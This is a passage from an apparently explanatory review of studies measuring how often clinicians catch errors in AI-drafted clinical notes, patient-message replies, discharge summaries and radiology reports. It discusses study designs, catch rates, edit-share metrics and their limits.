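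Two other experiments did include a comparison, though neither used patient messages. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores, according to NEJM Clinician, even though everyone had completed 20 hours of AI training. Because both groups saw suggestions, the trial can't show whether physicians would do better with no advice.

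In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers, one qualified radiologist and two in training, each reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half the scans they edited a simulated AI draft, and for the other half they started from the standard template for a normal scan. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of the cases. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in all the signed reports.

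Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 significant errors, and those that began as templates averaged 0.38. That is about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. Although half of the cases had planted errors, there was no sign that drafts made the final reports worse. But the drafts also contained real findings that readers might otherwise have overlooked, and the readers had the scan in front of them, which is a better source record than most physicians have when they answer a message. With only three readers, a substantial effect in either direction is still possible, and four members of the team worked part-time for a radiology AI company. The error count also combined planted errors that readers missed with errors they made themselves, so it doesn't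 give a catch rate.

Biro and colleagues' study also seems to have had no group that was warned about errors. Other researchers have begun to test such measures, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians.

### When clinicians know to look

Several teams have explicitly told clinicians to find the errors in a set of clinical texts. Their results suggest how well reviewers can do when checking is their only task.

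For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha and colleagues assembled 3,848 texts, each of which was either correct or contained one error. Most came from medical exam questions, where annotators created errors by writing in a wrong answer, and 488 were real notes from three hospital systems. The errors were wrong diagnoses, treatments, drugs, next steps in care or disease-causing organisms. The test set had 925 texts, 51.3% of which contained an error, and two doctors reviewed 569 of the 925. They had to decide whether each text had an error and, if so, identify the sentence containing it and correct it.

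One doctor classified 79.6% of the texts correctly and the other 71.6%, compared with about half expected by chance. Their detection rates varied by type of error. The first doctor flagged 83% of the texts with a wrong diagnosis and 72% of those with a wrong treatment. The second flagged 82% of those with a wrong drug but only 43% of those with a wrong organism, although there were few of these. Across all error types, weighted by how common each was in the test set, the first doctor flagged about 81% of faulty texts and the second about 71%.

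The two doctors' accuracy and detection rates also imply that they wrongly flagged about 22% and 28% of correct texts, assuming their sample had the same mix of correct and faulty texts as the whole test set. OpenAI's o1-preview, in the same test, flagged about 95% of faulty texts, a far higher share than either doctor. It also flagged about 62% of correct texts, and its overall accuracy was only 67.5%.

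False alarms make up a larger share of objections when errors are rare. In a set where half the texts are wrong, about 80% of the first doctor's objections would be justified. If the same doctor applied the same standard to drafts of which 10% were wrong, only 29% of the objections would be justified. Most reviewers would probably become more reluctant to object when errors are rare, which would reduce their false alarms but also lower their catch rate. This is another reason not to assume that a catch rate from a test with many errors applies to ordinary work.

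Flagging a faulty text is also easier than finding the error in it. When the doctors had to name the right sentence as well, their accuracy fell to 65.9% and 66.8%. On the real hospital notes, the first doctor classified 76% correctly but identified the right sentence in only 42%. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which used the same collection, reports that physicians rarely chose a sentence next to the error, a mistake that models made often. But the first doctor's results suggest that physicians can still object to a note for the wrong reason, and they might then change a correct sentence and sign the note with the error still in it.

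*MEDEC* tests medical judgment more than checking against a source. The doctors had no transcript or chart, and none of the planted errors was an omission. The result is therefore better evidence of how likely a reviewer is to catch bad advice in a portal reply than of how likely they are to notice an invented symptom in a visit note.

Radiologists have taken similar tests on radiology reports. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports. The errors included omissions, inserted words, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of them. Less senior specialists and residents (doctors still in training) each found 80.0% as a group, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

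*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported much more varied results from 12 radiologists in China. Each read 100 reports, with 64 errors planted across half of them. On average they found 65% of the errors, ranging from 35.9% to 93.8%. Detection improved with experience, from 36% to 53% among the four residents, to 66% to 70% among the four mid-level radiologists and 72% to 94% among the four seniors. The radiologists raised false alarms in 2% to 8% of reports. On average, they caught about 73% of left–right confusions and 62% of omissions, but many of the omissions were visible within the report, such as a finding that was described but missing from the conclusion.

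| Test | Reviewers | Task | Texts with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, portal replies | 20 primary care physicians | Review and edit | 22% | About 33% |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues, clinical texts | 2 doctors | Find errors | 51% | About 71% and 81% (texts flagged) |
| RSNA, radiology reports | 6 radiologists | Find errors | 50% | 80% to 89% |
| Shen and colleagues, emergency radiology reports | 12 radiologists | Find errors | 50% | 36% to 94% |

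Physicians who were reviewing and editing caught about half as many errors as the average reader in the lowest-scoring of the other tests. The instruction to look for errors probably helped readers in those other tests, but the tests also differed in their errors, their reviewers and how often errors appeared, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. Even readers who knew there were errors and had no other task often missed a third of them.

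Shen and colleagues made errors unusually common so that they could compare readers efficiently. For contrast, they ran an AI model over 800 real reports, and senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 (14.6%). The true share may be higher, because this process could find only errors the model flagged.

### A stronger test

A better test of AI-drafted messages would use errors the tool had actually made. Researchers would audit a large sample of its drafts and choose perhaps 24 errors at random, so that common kinds appeared more often than rare ones. Each physician would review drafts containing four of the 24, in different combinations. The results would show how much the miss rate varies from error to error, which a study with only four errors cannot measure well.

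Each draft would have two versions, one with the error and one without. A physician who reviewed both would notice the difference, so half the physicians would get the faulty version and half the correct one. The researchers could then compare how often each group changed the sentence that differed. If 60% rewrote it in the faulty draft and 55% in the correct one, most of the apparent catches would be habitual editing.

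Physicians would also be randomly assigned to write replies from scratch, edit drafts, or edit drafts after a warning. Scorers who didn't know which group each reply came from would check every final reply against the same list, for example whether it told the parents to take the child to the emergency room that day. One study that Hu and colleagues reviewed used part of this design. Six cancer specialists answered invented messages with and without AI drafts, and their replies were more alike with the drafts. The researchers didn't plant errors, though, so they couldn't measure how often a draft led a physician to make a mistake.

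A comparison like this needs many more than 20 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a warning cut the miss rate from 65% to 50%, researchers would need about 167 independent decisions per group. If each physician handled four errors, with the same illustrative correlation of 0.3, each group would need about 79 physicians. Testing a realistic error rate would take even more work. If 5% of drafts were faulty, each physician would need to review 80 drafts to encounter four errors. One compromise is to give some physicians many errors and others few, and measure how quickly the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

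Visit notes need a different test because clinicians check them largely from memory. Each physician could see several actors playing patients. Researchers would then add errors to the AI scribe's drafts and return the notes for signature at the end of the session. The physician would remember each visit as a treating doctor would, and a recording would show what the patient had said.

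## Tracing real errors from draft to signed document

Researchers can also measure a catch rate without planting errors. In everyday work, clinicians correct some errors in AI drafts and miss others. A researcher who keeps both the draft and the signed document can check afterward which errors remained.

### How a trace works

The researcher needs three documents for each patient: the draft as the clinician first saw it, the version the clinician signed, and the source record. Auditors compare the draft with the source record and label every error. They then check whether the clinician corrected each error in the signed version. Finally, they compare the signed version with the source record to find any new errors the clinician added.

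Suppose the doctor in the invented blood pressure consultation corrects one of the draft's four errors by deleting "Denies chest pain" and accidentally changes the follow-up from two weeks to two months. The catch rate is 25%, but the signed note still has four errors, three from the draft and one the doctor added.

Auditors should label the errors in the draft before they see the signed version. Otherwise, the clinician's corrections would point them to errors that were caught and inflate the catch rate.

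Unlike a test with planted errors, a trace shows what clinicians catch when the stakes are real and errors occur at the model's actual rate. But researchers can't control which errors occur. If a tool gets only two doses wrong during a study, the study will provide little evidence of how well clinicians catch wrong doses. The count also leaves out any error that auditors miss.

Errors also can't be traced if the source record is gone, as is often the case with AI scribes that delete their recordings. Hospital discharge documents are drafted from the chart, which is kept, and this may be one reason most of the studies described here concern them. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, few researchers have compared real drafts from AI scribes with the notes clinicians signed.

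### Dictated notes and their two reviewers

Researchers used this method before language models wrote clinical notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) traced errors through 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Speech recognition software produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

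To produce an accurate transcript, a pharmacy or medical student played each audio recording repeatedly at different speeds and used the patient's chart to resolve unclear passages. Annotators then compared all three versions of the note with this transcript. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

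| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but transcriptionists accounted for most of it. The number of notes with a clinically significant error fell by 121, with 106 (88%) of that drop due to transcriptionists and 15 (12%) to physicians. Of the 447 clinically significant errors that disappeared, 427 (96%) did so at the transcriptionist's stage and 20 (4%) at the physician's.

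Clinicians who use an AI scribe usually have no transcriptionist to check the draft first, so the physicians' results are the better guide to what these clinicians might catch. The notes physicians received had 41 clinically significant errors, and the notes they signed had 21. If the physicians added no errors, they caught 49% (95% interval, 34% to 64%).

The transcriptionists' equivalent figure was 91%, but this doesn't show that physicians were worse at proofreading. Transcriptionists went first, so they could fix the easy errors and leave physicians the hard ones. Correcting the text was also their whole job. And the students who wrote the reference transcripts could consult the transcriptionist's version, so they may have copied some of its mistakes, which would make the transcriptionists look more accurate than they were.

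Physicians also reviewed many notes late. The median time to signature was about 23 hours and the average was four and a half days, long enough that a physician might have forgotten some of what they had dictated. They corrected some kinds of errors more than others. Errors in drug names and doses fell from 15 to 6 between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, but errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and errors in physical examination findings stayed at 15.

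Some physicians may have signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they typed question marks around a blank for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. In a less visible error, a physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to be taken every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

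The study also makes it possible to estimate how many errors the annotators missed. Two of them independently checked the same 33 notes and found 329 errors between them, but both found only 171 of these. If the first annotator found *n*₁ errors, the second found *n*₂, and both found *m*, then the second found a fraction *m*/*n*₁ of the first one's errors. If the second annotator found the same fraction of all *N* errors, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, which gives

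*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

The annotators found 329 distinct errors, 171 of which both found, so their separate totals add up to 329 + 171 = 500. If each found 250, the estimated total number of errors, *N*, is 250 × 250/171, or about 365. About 36 errors, or 10% of the total, would have been missed by both annotators. The true number is probably higher, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too. Most of the 158 errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information.

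These annotators could compare the notes with a transcript of the audio. Auditors who have to search a whole hospital chart may miss more errors. If two of them work independently, they can use the same calculation.

### A trial in a pediatric emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a randomized trial published in October 2026, traced errors in AI drafts. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents for one group from standard templates, and a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

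Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) before signing. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly (27%). The abbreviation "OM", for example, can mean otitis media (an ear infection) or osteomyelitis (a bone infection).

The 95% Wilson intervals are 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Yesil suggests that doctors skim past wrong expansions because the expansions look plausible.

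The uncertainty may be greater than this, because a model that expands an abbreviation wrongly once will probably repeat the error in other charts. If the 22 wrong expansions came from only three or four abbreviations, the result might depend on whether this department's doctors happened to notice those few.

Across both kinds of error, doctors corrected 24 of 44 (55%) and left 20 in the 58 signed documents. Yesil gives no figures for omissions, which made up most of the errors in several of the earlier counts, so the overall catch rate may be far from 55%.

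The remaining errors don't seem to have been dangerous. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential, in either group. But only 58 of the records began as AI drafts. If 5% of such records had a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁸ = 0.05). The trial therefore can't rule out a rate as high as about one in 20. At that rate, a department that discharges 50 children a day with AI-drafted records would have two or three records with serious discrepancies daily.

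The trial's main outcome was how well families understood the visit when tested at follow-up. The two groups scored almost the same, with a difference of −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

### When editing makes a draft worse

Besides missing errors, clinicians can remove correct information or add new mistakes when they edit a draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* suggests that this harm sometimes outweighs their corrections. Six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. Three other physicians rated the handwritten notes, the AI drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

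| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but less complete and less correct. Some loss of completeness may be acceptable in exchange for a shorter note. The drop in correctness is harder to attribute to shortening, because cutting a true statement shouldn't make the rest of the note less accurate. Physicians may have introduced mistakes as they rewrote, or cut details that a statement needed to be correct.

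Both falls were small, though, and the raters often disagreed, especially about correctness, where their agreement was 0.39 (1 is perfect). Each rater also saw the same 50 drafts six times, once for each physician's edited version. When the researchers used only the ratings from each rater's first look at a case, neither fall was statistically significant, although this check had much less data. The safest conclusion is that editing didn't noticeably improve the drafts' accuracy.

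One reason may be that there was little to correct. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found only six omissions and one unsupported addition, so a few mistakes made while rewriting could outweigh all the corrections.

The unsupported addition described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The 95% interval for that catch rate is 44% to 97%, and a single error can't represent unsupported additions in general. These physicians had written their own note on the same patient shortly before, so they probably knew the case better than someone who reads the chart only to check a draft.

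The researchers checked the six omissions against the handwritten notes. Of the 36 notes on those cases, 21 (58%) left out the same fact as the draft, and the researchers concluded that the missing facts were probably not critical to safety. But the other 15 notes included it, so physicians often thought it worth recording. The researchers didn't report how many of the omissions physicians restored when they edited the drafts, so the catch rate for these errors is unknown.

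A small randomized trial in Kyoto found that editing improved AI drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 eye doctors prepare discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Eight doctors edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who didn't know how each document was produced rated the unedited drafts lowest for quality, and in most respects they rated the edited drafts above those written from scratch.

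The difference may come from the drafts. The Korean team trained its model on 592 of the hospital's own cases. The Kyoto team used a small, fast model to fill in a template, which may have left the doctors more to improve. But Takayama and colleagues had only one specialist rate each case, and two of the five specialists had written the cases. Neither study shows how many errors doctors corrected in an average draft, because the ratings combine corrections with changes in style and content.

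### Errors left after three minutes of editing

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors left in AI and human drafts after clinicians edited them. The study covered 100 hospital stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York. For each stay, it used two versions of the hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. An AI drafted one, and the patient's own physicians wrote the other.

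Ten residents edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to improve each text. Eight senior hospital physicians then read the chart for ten minutes and compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

The physicians judged that the edited AI drafts were more complete than the human versions but contained more invented or wrong statements. On accuracy, they preferred the human version in 52 comparisons (26%) and the AI version in 19 (9.5%), and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 preferences were slight, but the physicians rated the human version significantly better in nine. In group discussions, they blamed many of the AI version's errors on awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

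The comparison is fair on editing time, since both versions got three minutes. But a physician had already attended to the human version before the study, while the residents were the first people to check the AI draft. In practice, too, a clinician's review is the only one the draft gets.

Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. It's weak evidence about current tools because the system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could read only a limited amount of text at once. The system therefore had to work from summaries of summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. The team also didn't label the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them, so it's unclear whether the residents caught most of the errors or very few.

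### Studies that stop at the draft

Two larger hospital studies of AI-drafted discharge summaries had often encouraging results, but neither counted the errors that remained after review. In the first, Stanford researchers built a tool that drafted a summary of each patient's stay every day and emailed it to the physicians on a 24-bed unit. Over ten weeks in 2025, the tool covered 384 discharges, and the 11 physicians used its text in 57% of them, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

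The physicians gave feedback on 100 of the unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the one draft that a physician thought likely to cause moderate harm. It included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

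TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying the omissions "were identifiable during physician review." This is true by definition, because the researchers learned about the omissions from the physicians who noticed them. If a physician overlooked an omission, that draft might well be among the 88 rated harmless.

Some of these physicians would have had trouble noticing what was missing. April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts most useful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anemia, which mattered for later care and which she hadn't been fully aware of. If the draft had left it out, she might not have known to add it.

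The second study compared summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays. According to Imperial College London, GPT-4o-mini drafted the summaries for half of the stays from the patients' records, and the other half had their original summaries by clinicians. The study was much larger than *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, in which an Imperial team developed a drafting tool on 43 stays and tested it on nine.

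Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged whether summaries written by AI and by clinicians were fit to sign, without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate and complete, and less likely to have errors or omissions that could cause harm.

These results suggest that the AI drafts were at least as good as what clinicians had been writing, which helps in deciding whether to introduce them, but they don't show whether the doctors caught the drafts' errors. Imperial College London acknowledges that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information, and a doctor's approval counted as a success in the study even if the doctor had overlooked an error.

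## What records of clinicians' edits can and cannot show

A program can easily record clinicians' edits to every note a hospital produces by comparing the draft saved in the drafting software with the signed version in the health record. But an edit alone doesn't show whether the draft was wrong. To find errors, someone has to compare every draft with its source record, which is slow.

### How edit share is calculated

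The usual summary of such a comparison is the edit share, roughly the proportion of a draft's words that the clinician changed. The exact formula varies. For an AI scribe tested at UC Davis Health in California, the vendor's figures amount to

edit share = (words added + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the final note

The amlodipine note from the invented blood pressure consultation has 22 words and four errors. The table shows the formula's result for four ways a doctor might handle the note.

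| What the doctor does | Errors corrected | Edit share |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the note unedited | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Changes "10 mg" to "5 mg" | 1 of 4 | 1/22 = 5% |
| Rewrites the last sentence as "No medication change, follow up in 2 weeks" | 0 of 4 | 6/23 = 26% |
| Corrects the dose, credits the husband's remark to him, deletes "Denies chest pain" and adds the dizzy spells | 4 of 4 | 13/26 = 50% |

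The doctor who only rephrases the plan has an edit share more than five times that of the doctor who corrects the dose. If the draft had been correct, the ideal edit share would have been 0%.

Dividing by the length of the final note can also give odd results. A doctor who cuts a 200-word draft to 100 words has an edit share of 100%. One who keeps every word of a 100-word draft and adds 100 more has an edit share of 50%.

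Other researchers use different formulas. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, calculated the percentage of "words adjusted" from the difference in length between the draft and the reply, so a complete rewrite of the same length would score 0%. By this measure, doctors adjusted a median of 46% of words when they ignored the draft and started from a blank page, and 51% when they started from the draft but kept almost none of it. Comparing edit shares from different hospitals is therefore of little use unless they were calculated with the same formula.

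Even a perfect formula for measuring edits wouldn't give a catch rate. Clinicians would make an average of 0.4 corrections per note if drafts averaged one error and they caught 40% of them, or if drafts averaged half an error and they caught 80%. An edit log records those corrections mixed with changes of style, but not how many errors the drafts contained. A hospital whose edit share falls over a year therefore can't tell from the log whether the software improved or the clinicians stopped checking.

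### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports both edit data and physicians' error reports. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for the pilot used the AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356.

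The physicians used a short form to mark four kinds of problem: omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions", meaning things someone said during the visit that the draft got wrong or credited to the wrong person. They also rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant a potentially serious risk.

| Problem | Drafts with it | Drafts where it was potentially serious |
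|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these, potentially serious | | 19 (5.3%) |

Omissions were the most common problem, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

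These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed. The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and took 38 seconds to fill in the form. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with recorded transcripts, which would probably reveal more errors.

Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 individual notes. The median edit share was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unedited. Physicians' average edit shares ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Since they all used the same scribe, differences in draft accuracy probably don't explain such a wide range on their own.

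The results by specialty also suggest that much of the editing had little to do with errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave the top score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median edit share in their specialty was 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice, where some drafts scored poorly. The 34.4% figure comes from only 21 notes, but it is what one would expect if these doctors were reworking accurate drafts to suit their specialty.

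If physicians in the pilot were as likely to edit drafts with serious errors as drafts without them, about 0.8% of drafts (5.3% with serious errors × 14.9% unedited), or roughly 60 of the 7,545 notes, had a serious error and went unedited. The true number could be anywhere from zero, if physicians edited every draft with a serious error, to about 400, if they edited none of them.

For the errors in the 5.3%, the number is probably well below 60, because physicians had noticed these errors and someone who has just rated an error as dangerous will usually correct it. But the calculation excludes serious errors that nobody noticed, and those are the most likely to remain in an unedited note.

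The two samples also differ in their mix of specialties. Family and internal medicine supplied 97% of the notes with edit data but 83% of the rated drafts, and dermatology and obstetrics had ratings but no edit data. Linking edits to ratings for each note would have helped only a little, because if the edit data were missing at random, about 45 of the 356 rated drafts would have them, and only two or three of those would contain a serious error.

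The estimate also leaves out the seriously wrong drafts that physicians did edit, which would number about 340 under the same assumption. Some of these probably still contained the error after editing, since doctors in the pediatric emergency trial edited most drafts and left errors in the documents they signed.

Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time, as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. If the share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 40% in a month when the software hadn't changed, for example, a hospital would have good reason to audit a sample. It would need the audit to find out whether errors were getting through.

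### What clinicians change in a scribe's draft

Researchers can learn more from an edit log by reading the edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders classified the changes that 73 clinicians at UC Irvine made to 200 notes from two AI scribes. They found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 passages of one or more sentences.

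Most edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. A passage could fall into more than one category. Clinicians changed terminology in 11.6% and tone or certainty in 7.2%.

This doesn't show that clinicians spend most of their editing on factual errors, because a change to clinical content isn't necessarily a correction. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" (twice a day) to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which looks like a corrected dose. But changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that was already true, and replacing "Lexapro" with "escitalopram" swaps a brand name for the generic name of the same drug.

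The coders had no recordings of the visits, and the researchers didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were right. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. The study therefore can't show how many of the edits corrected errors or which errors clinicians missed.

The same research group then asked clinicians for their reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine, nearly all of them frequent users of the scribe. Correcting inaccuracies was the least common of the four main reasons:

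- 26 edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read
- 25 edited to add the precision and detail their specialty expects
- 25 edited to meet billing, legal or evidentiary standards
- 17 edited to correct inaccuracies

These counts are of people who mentioned each reason, so they don't show what share of edits each reason accounts for. Some edits in these categories also correct errors as this reference defines them. For example, several clinicians said they added symptoms that the patient had denied and the scribe had left out. Those edits are classed as specialty detail, but they also correct omissions.

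Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which the scribe picked up when a nurse came into the room.

Clinicians made other edits for reasons that comparing the note with a transcript would not reveal. A neurosurgeon made sure notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving an operation. Another specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the patient is later diagnosed with it.

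In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of caution by searching 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe". Clinicians replaced unhedged wording with hedged wording in 4,803 sections and did the reverse in 3,135. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred only 71 times.

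The researchers concluded that clinicians tend to make drafts more tentative. That fits the interviews, but the word counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Hedging terms in the reworded text rose from 6,990 to 10,381, while the average reworded section grew from 3.8 words to 5.45. The rate therefore rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 hedging terms per 100 words, and nearly all of the increase came from clinicians writing more. The list of terms also included common words such as "or" and "if", and it had 386 terms signaling uncertainty but only 46 signaling certainty. Longer text will therefore tend to look more uncertain by this measure, whatever the clinician intended.

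In 90% of the sections, the rewording didn't change the hedging. Where a clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to", the log doesn't show whether the scribe had overstated what the clinician said or the clinician became more careful when writing it down.

### Emergency doctors who added and rarely deleted

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) went further by checking edits against the transcript. It compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 patients at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, where twenty doctors used the scribe over four weeks in 2025. Drafts were typically 168 words long. The doctors added a median of 50 words to each and deleted a median of zero.

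In total, the doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The formula used at UC Davis would give an edit share of over a third, but the doctors deleted only 5% of the scribe's words.

The researchers used a language model to judge whether the transcript already contained what the doctors added. By its judgments, the transcript contained 722 of the 872 additions (83%), or nearly three per note. The scribe had left this information out and the doctors put it back, so most of these additions are probably corrected omissions. That makes them more informative than an edit share, but they still don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the omissions that the doctors failed to restore.

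The other 150 additions weren't in the transcript. Some may have been examination findings or conclusions that the doctor never said aloud, which no scribe could have included.

A median of zero deletions means that doctors kept every word of the draft in at least half of the notes. Any false statement in those drafts went uncorrected unless the doctor added something that contradicted it. The drafts may have contained nothing false, but other AI scribes produce enough unsupported statements that a hospital with this pattern should check.

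Akhlaghi and colleagues also estimated that the scribe saved 7.1 hours of documentation over the 248 notes. They assumed, without timing the doctors, that each doctor read the draft once at 238 words a minute, an average adult reading speed, which allows about 45 seconds per note. That leaves no time to stop and check a dose or replay part of a recording, so a doctor who reviewed drafts thoroughly would save less. At least one of them lists the scribe's vendor as an affiliation.

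### How often clinicians use drafted replies

For portal messages, health systems can also log whether the clinician used the draft at all. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them when they replied. In primary care, pharmacists used 44%, physicians and advanced practice clinicians 15%, and nurses 11%, although the study included only eight of these pharmacists and four of these nurses.

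*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports almost the same rate, 19.4%, among 75 professionals at a New York health system. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the model's instructions. The model also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

Both studies counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", but a clinician can click it and then use little or none of the text. At the University Medical Center in Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, a far higher rate than in the American studies. Only 43% of those replies matched the draft by at least 10% on a measure of shared words, so about a quarter of all replies started from the draft and met that threshold. The researchers suggest that some doctors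 clicked the wrong button and then deleted the text.

When doctors in Groningen kept the draft, they typically kept 86% of it. The paper infers from its findings on use and editing that the tool is safe. Those findings can't show this, because the researchers didn't count errors in the drafts or the replies.

A reply can also keep most of a draft's words but change the most important part. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an example from San Diego, in which a patient's pharmacy had a medicine available in a 1.75 mg dose. The draft included an offer to write a new prescription for that dose. The physician kept the greeting and much of the other text, but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about side effects.

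### What reading and writing times add

Checking a draft carefully takes time, so the time clinicians spend should indicate how carefully they check. The San Diego study has some of the best evidence because it randomly assigned 52 physicians to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had none. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased the time before physicians began a reply by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). The time they spent writing didn't change significantly, and their replies were 17.9% longer.

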